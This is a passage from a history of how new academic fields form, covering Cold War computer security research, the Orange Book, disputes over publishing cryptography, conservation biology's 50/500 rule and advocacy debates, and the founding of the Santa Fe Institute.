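In October 1967 the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which was already paying for much of computer science, organized a task force under Ware. Its report was the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970). According to the preface, everything in the report could be found in a good technical library, but it was classified because the board expected readers to take the contents for official policy. The task force proposed labelling users, terminals and files by level of secrecy and preventing anyone from reading material above their own level. It also warned that no existing system could safely serve cleared and uncleared users together, and that operating systems were too large to test under every condition.

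The Air Force still needed such systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Military Airlift Command, which flew mostly unclassified cargo but occasionally had secret missions, and wanted to handle both on the same computers. Major Roger Schell, an Air Force officer with a recent doctorate from MIT, thought that Ware's group had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions. He commissioned a second study in 1972. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), urged the Air Force to start a research program "without delay". *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that the panel estimated that the lack of secure shared machines cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and asked for $8 million to solve the problem.

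The panel had good reason to distrust ordinary testing. Teams working for the military had got around the controls of every existing system they tried, even after programmers had spent millions of dollars on repairs. Schell also saw that a failed attempt would prove little, because the team might have lacked skill or imagination. He wanted a small core of software, the "security kernel", to check every request for access, and he wanted a mathematical definition of security to verify the kernel against.

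### The Bell–LaPadula model

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied the definition between 1972 and 1976. They worked at MITRE, a non-profit that gave the Air Force technical advice.

Suppose a computer holds secret and unclassified files, and Alice has clearance for the secret ones but Bob does not. The rule against reading up stops Bob from opening a secret file. But Alice runs programs she did not write, and one of them might do its advertised job while also copying a secret file into an unclassified one. Bob could then read the copy without breaking any rule. Nobody could inspect every program for such behaviour, so Bell and LaPadula added a rule against writing down, which bars a program from writing to unclassified files while it can read secret ones.

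| | Secret file | Unclassified file |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's program, while it has a secret file open | May read and write | May read but not write |
| Bob's program | May add material but not read | May read and write |

Bob may add to a file he cannot read, since doing so reveals nothing to him. Let L(x) be the level of file x. A program that reads file a may write to file b only if L(b) ≥ L(a). If another program then copies from b to c, L(c) ≥ L(b), so L(c) ≥ L(a). However many times programs copy the material, it cannot end up in a file below its original level.

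Bell and LaPadula treated the computer as a series of states, each recording who has access to what. They proved that a system remains secure if it starts in a secure state and every permitted change of state obeys the rules. An evaluator could therefore check each step on its own, without checking every sequence in which an intruder might combine them.

A security officer's rule about documents had become a problem about sets and proofs, which a university researcher could work on without a clearance. It also suited the many computer scientists who were then trying to prove mathematically that programs do what their designers intend. Defence agencies paid for groups at the research institute SRI, the University of California at Los Angeles and elsewhere to apply these methods to security. Some results were purely theoretical. A 1976 analysis showed that determining whether a protection system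 is safe is, in general, equivalent to the halting problem, which Turing had proved no procedure can always solve.

The model was less successful as a description of real machines. A program that sends documents of every level to a printer has to break the rule against writing down, so designers had to exempt such programs and show separately that they could be trusted. Programs could also signal to each other indirectly, for instance through the timing of a shared processor, and designers could only slow these signals. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described a "System Z" that responds to any request by lowering every label to the lowest level. Anyone can then read all its secrets without any program reading up or writing down. McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem still held for this system, though MacKenzie and Pottinger note that specialists disagreed about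 whether he had refuted the model. At the least, his example shows that security also depends on who may change the labels.

Proofs about whole systems were also very slow to produce. SRI began work on a "Provably Secure Operating System" in 1973 and wrote a 400-page specification. Seven years later its researchers suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". On one project that did finish, specialists verified perhaps two to six lines of code per working day. Probably fewer than 200 people had the necessary training.

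### The Orange Book

In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, who ran the Defense Department's computer security program, wanted companies to sell secure systems commercially and the government to grade them. He proposed putting the graders in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The NSA had always kept its methods secret and told contractors exactly what to build, while computer security researchers expected to publish. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told Walker "I will never let that happen", and they settled on a separate centre inside the NSA.

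In August 1983 the centre published its grading criteria, known as the Orange Book. The lowest grade, D, meant minimal protection. Lipner reports how many evaluations ended in each higher grade.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users decide who may see their files | 33 |
| B1 | Labels, with rules against reading up and writing down | 28 |
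| B2 and B3 | A formal model of security and a more rigorous design | 11 |
| A1 | A formal proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

The centre's staff had expected companies to begin in class C and work their way up. Few did, and several of the evaluations in the higher classes were repeats for newer versions of one product. An evaluation could take years, so a certified system was expensive and out of date by the time it went on sale. Government buyers often waived their own requirements and bought cheaper systems, which left fewer customers to share the cost. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version of its A1 system. Digital Equipment tested a security kernel with customers but cancelled it in 1990 for lack of a market.

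Commercial customers did not want what the military had asked for. Banks worried more about unauthorized changes to data than about disclosure, and they had no system of clearances. Computing was also moving from shared mainframes to networks, where it was often unclear how to apply the Bell–LaPadula rules. In the late 1990s, a new industry that searched for flaws in commercial software showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. By then several countries were replacing their national evaluation schemes with a set of international criteria.

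Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He grants that it made companies take security more seriously, but he thinks it led researchers and vendors into dead ends such as formal models of mandatory security. He helped to review the criteria and later cancelled Digital's project, so he is not a neutral witness, but MacKenzie and Pottinger had described the same failing market 18 years earlier. Defence money gave the new field its first research community, but it also kept much of that community working on security as one customer defined it.

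### The dispute over publishing cryptography

University researchers who studied codes had a different problem with the NSA. The agency feared that foreign governments would read their work, but it did not deny that the work was good science.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which introduced principles that underlie modern encryption. The NSA regarded their technique as classified, although it accepted that they had used no classified material, according to an internal agency history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that publication might break the law on arms exports. The Institute published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference where he would present more. Meyer gave only his home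 address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that Inman denied any attempt to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

Hellman wrote a memo asking Stanford's lawyer for advice. He granted that secrecy about codes had been enormously useful in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed encryption too and that the lack of good commercial codes was itself a threat to national security. He was claiming part of the agency's own mission for open research, whereas Gieryn's scientists had defended their autonomy by separating basic research from weapons. The lawyer thought that publication was legal but advised against letting students face the risk. At Cornell that October, Hellman therefore presented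 two students' papers while they stood on the stage, and nobody prosecuted him.

The government had other ways to restrict research. The University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. The Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose how the device worked, under threat of a fine and two years in prison, but withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests. The government could also act less publicly through grants, because the National Science Foundation had agreed to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals. In 1980 Inman warned the foundation that the results of two proposed projects could harm national security. The NSA suggested that the applicants, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had helped to invent the widely used RSA encryption system, talk to it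 about funding. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his work. The foundation eventually funded both projects, on the condition that the researchers report any results that might need classification.

Inman also explored a law to restrict cryptographic research, but found no political support. A group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer, then negotiated a compromise. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that a voluntary system could become compulsory.

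By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with their authors. This review system was easy to run when a few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year. It lasted about a decade, and Inman recalled that it collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

The researchers had kept their right to publish, but the NSA still influenced funding and technical standards. In the 1970s it had already persuaded IBM to shorten the key in the national encryption standard, which made some attacks easier. It also began to award its own unclassified research grants. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) still listed review before publication and export rules among the causes of conflict between academic and government cryptographers.

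### From hackers to security researchers

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet and brought thousands of computers to a halt. The Defense Department responded by funding a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff collected reports of security flaws and sent out warnings, which were often vague to avoid helping intruders.

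Many hackers thought that this vagueness mainly protected software companies. Hackers explored computer systems for interest or status, often without permission, and most of the public saw them as criminals. *Wearing Many Hats*, a 2022 history by Goerzen and Coleman based on dozens of interviews, describes how hackers became respectable in roughly ten years. They published their findings openly and worked with journalists to change what people thought a hacker was.

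Much of the open publication took place on Bugtraq, an email list that Scott Chasin founded in November 1993. As Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs*, hackers discussed flaws there with system administrators, computer scientists and employees of software companies. Supporters of "full disclosure" said that intruders already knew about many flaws, so administrators needed the details to defend themselves. Opponents said that full disclosure armed attackers, and that using it to pressure companies was close to extortion. People who contributed useful findings began to call themselves "security researchers", whatever their background. They also divided their own community into "white hats", who cooperated with companies, and "black hats", who did not.

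Their main target was Microsoft, which at first dismissed reports of flaws in its products. In 1997 its staff had dinner with three of its critics in Las Vegas, and one of the critics later said he had nearly walked out. Five years later Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft began to hire hackers. It also employed Lipner, a veteran of the Orange Book, who led the team that designed its process for writing secure software.

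In May 1998, seven members of a Boston group called L0pht testified about weak security in government computers, at what the National Security Archive (2019) calls the US Senate's first hearing on cybersecurity. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998) lists them under names such as Mudge, Space Rogue and Weld Pond. Peter Neumann, who had worked on SRI's provably secure system, also testified, saying that the country's information infrastructure was full of vulnerabilities. Senator John Glenn said the testimony pointed to a threat to national security, although CBS News reported that some experts thought the group's boasts might be exaggerated. In an account published by the security company Veracode, Weld Pond recalls returning to Congress in 2003 under his real name, as research director of the consulting firm @stake.

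Like Combe and the phrenologists, the hackers bypassed the experts and appealed to the public. They had an advantage over Combe, because a software company could deny a flaw only until someone demonstrated it. It is hard to tell how much their campaign contributed to their success, because the internet boom, fears about the year 2000 and the attacks of September 2001 all increased the demand for security staff. Goerzen and Coleman argue that employers might not have trusted former hackers without the work of the 1990s. That is plausible, but much of their evidence comes from people who took part in that work.

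### Conferences, university centres and degrees

Academic researchers began building their own institutions before Bugtraq existed. The Defense Department's seminars on computer security began in July 1979 and grew into a national conference that ran until 2000. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers started an annual symposium on security and privacy in 1980, and cryptographers set up an international association soon afterwards. Hambrick and Chen would call this mobilization, and the government paid for much of it.

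The government also encouraged universities to teach the subject. In 1999 the NSA named seven universities, including Purdue, as centres of excellence in security education. Several hundred colleges and universities have since earned a similar label. The National Science Foundation funded scholarships for students who agreed to work for the government after graduation. Like the accreditation rule that helped strategic management, these programs gave universities a reason to hire specialists regardless of what other departments thought of their research. But the programs rewarded teaching, and a college could qualify without a strong research group.

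At first, teachers largely disagreed on what to cover. *Ware to Start?*, written some 30 years after the Ware report, recommended that courses begin with that report, because students who had read it seemed better prepared for formal models and secure operating systems. The main computing societies made security a required area of the model computer science degree in 2013. In 2017 they published separate guidelines for degrees in cybersecurity, which they called a computing-based discipline. ABET, which accredits American computing and engineering degrees, began accrediting cybersecurity degrees soon afterwards. Computer scientists had taken only six years to get from their first department, at Purdue, to Curriculum 68. Security specialists needed far longer, perhaps because they already had a place inside an existing discipline.

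### Whether security is a science

Even the field's main sponsors thought its research should be more scientific. *Science of Security* (van Oorschot, 2018) lists an effort sponsored by the NSA in 2008, a 2010 report for the Defense Department by JASON, a group of scientific advisers, and a 2017 National Academies study. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) compared work of this kind with the history and philosophy of science. It found that most people agreed with the goal, but there was little clarity about what "scientific" meant in security research and no consensus on what a science of security should look like.

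The field's history helps to explain the confusion. Bell and LaPadula's followers took science to mean proof, but a proof applies to a model, and System Z satisfied a model of security without being secure. Hackers relied on break-ins, which can show that a system is insecure, but as Schell had noticed in the 1970s, a failed break-in does not show that a system is safe. Attackers also adapt to new defences, so a measurement may not stay true for long.

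Jonathan Spring, Tyler Moore and David Pym replied to such doubts later in 2017, in *Practicing a Science of Security*. They examined five common complaints, including that security researchers cannot run proper experiments and that their subject has no laws of nature. In their view, these complaints rest on a picture of science that philosophers have largely abandoned, and security researchers already practise a science. They thought it more useful to ask why that science so often gives unsatisfactory results.

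This is a good answer to the claim that security cannot be a science, and it fits Gieryn's finding that no fixed standard separates science from everything else. It is a weaker answer to Herley and van Oorschot, who complained partly that researchers do not agree on their aims. A referee choosing between a proof and a field study gets little help from learning that both can be scientific. A seminar notice from the University of Bonn, Swierzy and Pohl's *Make Security Scientific Again* (2025), suggests that the debate has not changed everyday training much. Its speakers say that most researchers learn methodology only during their doctorates and rarely ask whether their work is scientific.

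Universities hired security researchers without waiting for an answer. Most of these researchers work in computer science departments, where they win tenure and supervise doctoral students, and where computer scientists vote on their promotion. Computer science has not absorbed them completely, since they have their own conferences and increasingly their own degrees, but few universities have given them a department. Hackers gained acceptance mainly from employers, and they and academic researchers are still partly unfamiliar with each other. Goerzen and Coleman report in *Hacking Security* that when Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, opened the academic USENIX Security Symposium in 2019, he told the audience that he was nervous because "this is not my normal crowd".

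## Conservation biology, a science with a mission

Early research on computer security served customers who had asked for it, but the founders of conservation biology had no such customers. They were biologists who wanted to stop people from driving other species to extinction, and they built a mission-driven field, defined by an outcome as well as a subject.

Michael Soulé, a population biologist who had studied at Stanford under the environmentalist Paul Ehrlich, organized the first conference on conservation biology in San Diego in 1978. The book that he and Bruce Wilcox edited afterward, published in 1980, called the subject "a mission-oriented discipline". Soulé then left his post at the University of California to live in a Buddhist community, and later returned to academia in Michigan. In the Society for Conservation Biology's *The Soul(é) of Conservation*, a colleague recalls asking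 what "conservation" was when Soulé telephoned about a meeting on it. Soulé replied that, whatever it was, the colleague was doing it.

A second conference, in Ann Arbor in May 1985, led to the founding of the Society for Conservation Biology. More than 200 people came to its first annual meeting, in Montana in June 1987. Its journal, *Conservation Biology*, began that year under David Ehrenfeld of Rutgers University. Soulé was only an adjunct professor when he helped found the society, but the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson, Ehrlich and other well-known scientists supported the new field. The field therefore had the high-status insiders that Frickel and Gross expect in a successful movement.

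### Acting before the evidence is complete

Soulé's *What is Conservation Biology?* (1985) said that conservation biology is to ecology as surgery is to physiology. Governments were already deciding where to put parks and how to manage rare animals, often in haste, and they would not wait for ecologists to finish their research. Soulé called the field a "crisis discipline", in which "one must act before knowing all the facts" and rely on intuition as well as information.

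Soulé's example came from western New Guinea, where loggers and settlers were moving in quickly and the Indonesian government wanted to create national parks. Biologists recommended two large areas that none of them had ever visited, because they thought the areas probably contained species found nowhere else. Later expeditions confirmed this. The government fixed the park boundaries in 1981, and by 1985 development had ruled out all but minor changes to them, so waiting for more evidence would have risked losing the chance to protect these areas. But this is a single success, and Soulé did not report how often such guesses were wrong.

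He also drew a diagram that compared conservation biology to cancer biology, since both take methods from many other fields. Years later, in an interview for Reflections on Papers Past (*Revisiting Soule 1985*), he did not remember exactly why he had chosen cancer, but thought it was because both names start with C. A better justification is that cancer researchers openly want to cure cancer, and few people trust their results less because of it. The comparison is weaker in another way, because a patient usually shares the surgeon's aim, while a logger may not share the aim of a biologist who wants to close the forest.

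Soulé therefore stated the field's aims openly and listed them separately from its factual claims. He called the factual claims "functional postulates" and described them as working propositions based on a mix of evidence, theory and intuition.

| Functional postulate | What it means for conservation |
|---|---|
| Many species in a natural community evolved together | The loss of one plant can also wipe out the insects that depend on it |
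| Ecological processes fail when an area is too small | Species tend to survive longer in large reserves |
| In small populations, chance outweighs natural selection | A run of bad luck or inbreeding can finish off a small population |
| Reserves cannot maintain large, rare animals unaided | Managers have to move animals between reserves |

The second list contained four value judgements, or "normative postulates":

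- **Diversity of organisms is good.** It follows that untimely extinction is bad. Soulé did not object to natural extinctions, because new species normally make up for them.
- **Ecological complexity is good.** A city's gardens may hold more kinds of trees than the land did before, but the same roses and begonias grow in cities everywhere.
- **Evolution is good.** People should leave it room to continue in undisturbed habitats.
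- **The diversity of life has intrinsic value.** Species matter whether or not people can use them. Soulé thought this the most fundamental of the four.

He wrote that a statement such as the first "cannot be tested or proven". He also distinguished conservation from animal welfare. A biologist who leaves an injured rabbit to die is not failing in the mission, because natural selection works through such deaths.

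A recommendation needs something from each list. The fact that small populations often die out is a reason to protect large areas only when combined with the judgement that extinction is bad. Keeping the lists separate allowed a skeptical ecologist to test the facts without sharing the values. The separation was not complete, however, because Soulé himself noted that in his last two functional postulates he had assumed that continued evolution is good.

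### The 50/500 rule

The field's best claim to scientific standing came from population genetics, which biologists had accepted for decades. Every animal carries two copies of most genes, so a population of N animals has 2N copies of each of those genes. Each newborn receives a random sample of its parents' copies, and in a small population some versions disappear by chance. If we draw two copies of a gene at random from the new generation, the probability that both descend from the same copy in the previous generation is 1/(2N). On average, the population loses that share of its genetic variation each generation.

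The formula assumes an idealized population in which every animal has the same chance of breeding. Geneticists therefore replace N with the effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealized population that would lose variation at the same rate as the real one. Ne is usually smaller than the number of animals. If 10 males and 90 females breed, for example, the standard formula gives Ne = 4 × 10 × 90 / 100 = 36. The proportion of variation left after t generations is (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t.

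| Ne | Lost per generation | Lost after 10 generations | Lost after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 50 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

In the 1980 book, the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed that a population needs an Ne of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. An Ne of 50 limits inbreeding to 1 percent per generation, a rate that animal breeders had found tolerable. An Ne of 500 is the size at which mutation should replace genetic variation as fast as chance removes it. Experiments suggested that each generation, mutation adds about a thousandth of the variation that the environment causes in a trait. Chance removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of the genetic variation each generation. If genes and environment contribute equally to the trait's variation, the gain matches the loss when 1/(2Ne) = 1/1000, so Ne = 500.

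The same arithmetic helped zoos plan their breeding. Soulé and his colleagues wanted captive populations to keep 90 percent of their original genetic variation for 200 years. In that time, animals with ten-year generations go through 20 generations and need a constant Ne of about 95, while animals with two-year generations go through 100 and need about 475. Zoo records also supported the theory, as Katherine Ralls and Jonathan Ballou of the National Zoo in Washington found that inbreeding harmed a wide range of captive mammals.

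Franklin's figures soon reached government policy. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, used them to set two of its thresholds at 250 and 2,500 mature animals, which correspond to 50 and 500 if Ne is about a fifth of the adult population. Under the United Nations biodiversity framework of 2022, countries are asked to report what share of their populations have an Ne above 500.

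Geneticists have criticized the rule. Richard Frankham, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook, in *Genetics in conservation management* (2014), proposed doubling both figures, to 100 and 1,000. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, explains that the new short-term figure is meant to limit the loss of fitness to 10 percent over five generations. Franklin and others defended the old numbers, and Frankham's group replied in *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000* that the Red List thresholds should double as well. *On the consequences of ignoring purging on genetic recommendations* (2015) complicated all such rules by pointing out that inbreeding exposes harmful genes, so natural selection may remove some of them.

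Other critics objected to how people used the rule. Jamieson and Allendorf (2012), in *How does the 50/500 rule apply to MVPs?* (minimum viable populations), argued that conservationists often confused the two figures. A population below 50 may soon suffer from inbreeding. A population between 50 and 500 may eventually lose some of its ability to adapt, which is much less urgent. For example, *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* put the effective population size of otters in Wales and England clearly below 500, although the otters had been spreading.

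A related claim was that almost any species needs at least 5,000 adults to persist. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum viable populations*, found that neither data nor theory supported this as a general rule. Their criticism applies to using the formula 1/(2Ne) to set a single threshold for chimpanzees, otters and beetles, not to the formula itself, which is standard genetics. Officials wanted a number they could use, and the biologists who supplied one gained influence before they had established how reliable it was.

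### Wildlife managers, foresters and ecologists

Wildlife managers had reason to ask what was new about conservation biology. They had had their own professional society and journal since the 1930s, and one of their founders, Aldo Leopold, had argued that people owe moral duties to the land. Soulé answered that managers mostly served economic and recreational aims, and that they concentrated on a few valuable species, such as deer, ducks and timber trees, which make up a tiny part of living nature. He admitted that this contrast was beginning to fade. In Hambrick and Chen's terms, the field's claim to differentiation was real but fragile. Soulé did not strengthen it by recruiting a colleague over the telephone with the argument that the colleague was already doing the work.

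In the early 1990s, the ornithologist Dale Gawlik wrote that conservation biology was only then gaining wide acceptance. He traced its ideas to Leopold and to earlier field studies of prairie chickens and harriers, and he thought society's view of conservation was a major reason for the delay. His history supports the managers' view that they had started first. It also suggests why many of them could eventually accept the newcomers.

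Foresters had more to lose, since a biologist who found that a species needed old trees could stop them from cutting timber. A 1982 regulation required the US Forest Service to maintain viable populations of vertebrates in its forests. The agency needed someone to say what "viable" meant, and by 1985 it was building estimates of viability into its planning. In the early 1990s environmental groups sued to limit logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, home of the spotted owl, and the ecologist Peter Kareiva testified for them. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science*, loggers sat at the back of the Seattle courtroom with their children, holding placards that accused him of caring more about owls than about them. The law gave conservation biologists an audience whether or not foresters approved of their work, but it also made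 the two groups opponents in court.

Academic ecologists questioned both the field's evidence and its values. In the 1970s Jared Diamond had used studies of islands to argue that one large reserve was generally better than several small ones. Daniel Simberloff and Lawrence Abele replied that the theory behind this argument did not support it, since several small reserves can hold as many species. By 1985 Soulé accepted their point about numbers but maintained that species die out faster in small reserves, and he was writing a paper on the question with Simberloff. That dispute moved forward because both sides could count species, but the objection to a "mission" was harder to settle with data. Soulé's colleague recalls that the word clearly disturbed many scientists.

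### Whether open values cost credibility

American ecologists had argued about politics long before conservation biology existed. In 1946, after the Ecological Society of America stopped lobbying for nature reserves, some of its members formed a separate group, which later became The Nature Conservancy. In *Organizing Credibility* (2003), the sociologists Abby Kinchy and Daniel Kleinman examined how the society handled the line between science and politics. The society's members wanted to be useful to policymakers and also to appear neutral, and Kinchy and Kleinman found that long-established ways of talking and organizing shaped how members dealt with this tension. Eden (2006) cites the study for the point that boundary work may be more a professional routine than a deliberate strategy. This qualifies the picture of boundary work that Gieryn drew from Tyndall, who adjusted his description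 of science to suit each opponent.

Many conservation biologists feared that advocacy would damage their reputations. In *Credibility*, an editorial in the society's journal, Alagona (2008) replied that historians and sociologists of science had found no clear or universal link between credibility and objectivity. In the local negotiations over habitat plans that he had studied, the scientists the public trusted most had stated their biases, looked for common ground and listened to non-experts. He also cited Wilson, who had won support for conservation among evangelical Christians through personal contact.

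Alagona's evidence is about public trust. We can infer little from it about whether a chemist on a tenure committee would trust the same scientists, and Alagona noted that they were not the ones their peers considered objective. A new field has to persuade both groups, and openness about values may help it with the public but hurt it with other scientists.

The dispute became public in 2012. Erica Fleishman, an ecologist at the University of California at Davis, had become editor of *Conservation Biology* in January 2010. She asked authors to change lines that told governments what to do, although she never threatened to block a paper over them. Akst, in *To Advocate or Not?*, reported that the society's governing board declined to renew her contract because of these requests. The Chronicle Review's *Editor's Ouster Revealed a Split in the Discipline* (2013) gives more weight to a quarrel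 over the society's rules. Some board members had proposed requiring the journal to print their policy statements without peer review. Fleishman alerted her editorial board, many members objected, and the proposal failed. She lost her post soon afterwards.

Between a third and half of the editorial board then resigned. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott called the conflict partly generational, with younger scientists wanting purer science than the founders had. Age explains only part of it, since Ehrenfeld, the founding editor, was among those who resigned in Fleishman's defence. Paul Beier, then the society's president, wrote for the Endangered Species Coalition that large majorities of members had always supported advocacy, and he mocked the "petty obsession with pure objectivity" in some other disciplines. Members could support advocacy and still vote against the new rule without contradiction,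 because the rule would have exempted the board from peer review, which distinguishes a journal from a newsletter.

### The attempt to redefine the field

Later in 2012 two ecologists, Kareiva and Michelle Marvier of Santa Clara University, challenged the mission itself in *What Is Conservation Science?* Kareiva had become chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, by then the world's largest environmental organization. They thought Soulé had paid too little attention to people. They also used his comparison with medicine to criticize current practice. Since 1985 doctors had learned to rely on systematic reviews of many studies instead of personal experience, but conservation courses rarely taught students to do the same.

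Their new functional postulates began with the claim that no place on Earth is free of human influence. They added that nature often recovers from severe damage. Farmers had cleared almost all of Puerto Rico's forest, but most of its birds survived in coffee plantations until the trees grew back. Unlike Soulé's, their normative postulates were practical advice on how to succeed. They said conservationists should work in landscapes where people live, cooperate with corporations, pursue economic aims while protecting species, and respect human rights. They pointed out that governments had driven poor people off their land to create parks, and that excluding people sometimes failed even to protect nature. In one Indian park, a ban on grazing made the habitat worse.

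Soulé replied in *The "New Conservation"*, calling their view "a radical departure from conservation" and predicting that it would wipe out thousands of species. In 2013 he, Wilson and others complained about Kareiva to the president of The Nature Conservancy, and another ecologist compared Kareiva in print to a prostitute working for industry. In November 2014, more than 200 scientists supported an appeal in *Nature* for conservationists to accept both kinds of motive. A week later, Soulé and Kareiva spoke politely at the same meeting in Tacoma.

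Part of this quarrel is about facts. Soulé told the Tacoma audience that large predators survive only in national parks, while Kareiva and Marvier thought farms and working forests could protect a good deal. Field studies can test these claims species by species, and each may be true of different animals. The choice is harder when nobody uses a species and protecting it costs poor people money. Soulé's list gives a clear reason to save these species. Kareiva and Marvier said they did not want to undermine such ethical motives, but their practical rules offer less guidance when those motives conflict with human welfare.

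Kareiva also said, after 30 years of editing journals, that referees never criticized articles that confirmed "doom" and attacked those with better news. He recalled a paper that found no decline in certain warblers, which referees reviewed viciously because they feared it would weaken the case against cutting tropical forests. If he is right, the mission has affected which results get published, and that is a more serious problem for the field's standing than a sentence of advice at the end of a paper. But his evidence is his own recollections, and he was a party to the dispute.

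### Posts, journals and money

Kareiva and Marvier reported that the Society for Conservation Biology had more than 10,000 members by 2012. A year later, The Chronicle Review gave the figure as just over 5,000. The society's size is therefore uncertain, but both figures are far above the 200 people who came to Montana. At least two dozen journals now deal largely with conservation. The society added *Conservation Science and Practice* in 2019, and its staff page shows that it was still hiring editors in April 2026. It also runs a fellowship program for recent PhD graduates.

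In *Why I belong to SCB and what I hope SCB will do*, Beier (2011) wrote that his title, Professor of Conservation Biology, would not exist without the society. Many of his colleagues share departments with the people who once doubted them. The University of California at Davis has a Department of Wildlife, Fish, and Conservation Biology, and Colorado State University has one with almost the same name. In such departments, wildlife managers and conservation biologists teach the same students and vote on each other's tenure.

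The field has also had sponsors outside the universities from the start. In 1985 Soulé listed the World Wildlife Fund, the New York Zoological Society and the Smithsonian Institution alongside the National Science Foundation as supporters of its fieldwork. A charity that wants to save rhinos can pay for research simply because it is useful, as could the defence agencies that wanted better computers. But the mission can alienate other sources of support. Conservation Works' *A New Definition of Conservation* describes a state wildlife agency's 2023 draft policy, which promised to protect "the intrinsic value of non-human nature". Some hunters and fishers, already worried that interest in their sports was declining, were furious, and a few saw the draft as an animal-rights agenda.

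## Complexity science and the Santa Fe Institute

The scientists who founded the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico in 1984 were famous and had long experience with computers, but they spent about two years debating what to study. Conservation biologists, by contrast, knew what they wanted to protect before they had a society or a journal. The institute's founders eventually chose "complexity", and for roughly a decade they tried to make it a new science.

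George Cowan, a chemist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, led the effort to found the Santa Fe Institute. He had spent much of his career at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and in the early 1980s he also belonged to a council of scientists that advised the Reagan White House. *Review of the Santa Fe Institute* (Dillon, 2001), a Harvard study based partly on interviews, reports that Cowan thought scientists had become too specialized to help much with broad social problems. In 1982 he began holding weekly discussions with senior colleagues, most of them physicists. According to *Conception to birth* (German), the institute's own account of its early years, the group wanted a graduate school that would award PhDs but have no departments.

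The founders of the Santa Fe Institute agreed that computers could bring the sciences together, because physicists already used them to simulate systems whose equations nobody could solve by hand. They agreed on little else, with some wanting to study artificial intelligence and others preferring computer science or biology. Murray Gell-Mann, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on elementary particles, thought the proposals were too narrow to excite anyone. He wanted a "grand synthesis" comparable to plate tectonics or the theory of evolution.

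In the autumn of 1984 the group invited scientists from many fields to two workshops in Santa Fe and asked them what interested them. Several talked about simple parts that together produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts. The founders took this as their subject. Dillon writes that they deliberately kept "complexity" vague so that it would cover many sciences. The vagueness made it easy for researchers to join, but it weakened what Hambrick and Chen call differentiation, since an economist or biologist could reasonably ask which problems belonged to the new science rather than an old one.

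### Reputation, money and publicity

Frickel and Gross would expect founders of such high status to attract support, and at first these founders did. The workshop organizers sent many invitations because they expected refusals, but about 90 percent of those invited accepted. In *Complexity sciences* (2021), the sociologist Li Vigni quotes Cowan as saying that a list of Nobel winners and National Academy members made complexity "look more respectable".

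Reputation brought in less money than the founders had hoped. Gell-Mann wanted an endowment of $300 million, but the whole budget was $83,000 in 1985 and $97,000 in 1986. The MacArthur and Carnegie foundations had given $50,000 for the workshops. Gell-Mann was himself a MacArthur director, according to the biographical note in *Plectics*, a profile of him. German describes how personal connections also helped with the first large grants:

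| Funder | Support | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | $250,000 a year for four years | Cowan knew its head of research from the White House council |
| National Science Foundation | $250,000 a year for several years | Its director came to dinner at the home of David Pines, one of the founders |
| Citicorp, a bank | $1 million over four years | Its next chief executive met one of the institute's trustees at another foundation |

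At a dinner, a former governor of New Mexico told the director of the National Science Foundation that the agency's reviewers were experts who funded research they already knew, and asked how it could support anything new. This is a fair complaint about peer review, but it also served the interests of a group whose plans no existing panel of experts was likely to approve.

Citicorp had a more practical reason to pay. The bank had lost heavily in Latin America, and its managers wanted to know why their economists had not foreseen the trouble. In 1987 ten economists and ten scientists met for two weeks in Santa Fe. The physicists repeatedly attacked the economists' assumption that markets settle into equilibrium, and several collaborations followed. The bank's grant was a form of outside demand from a customer that had lost confidence in an established discipline.

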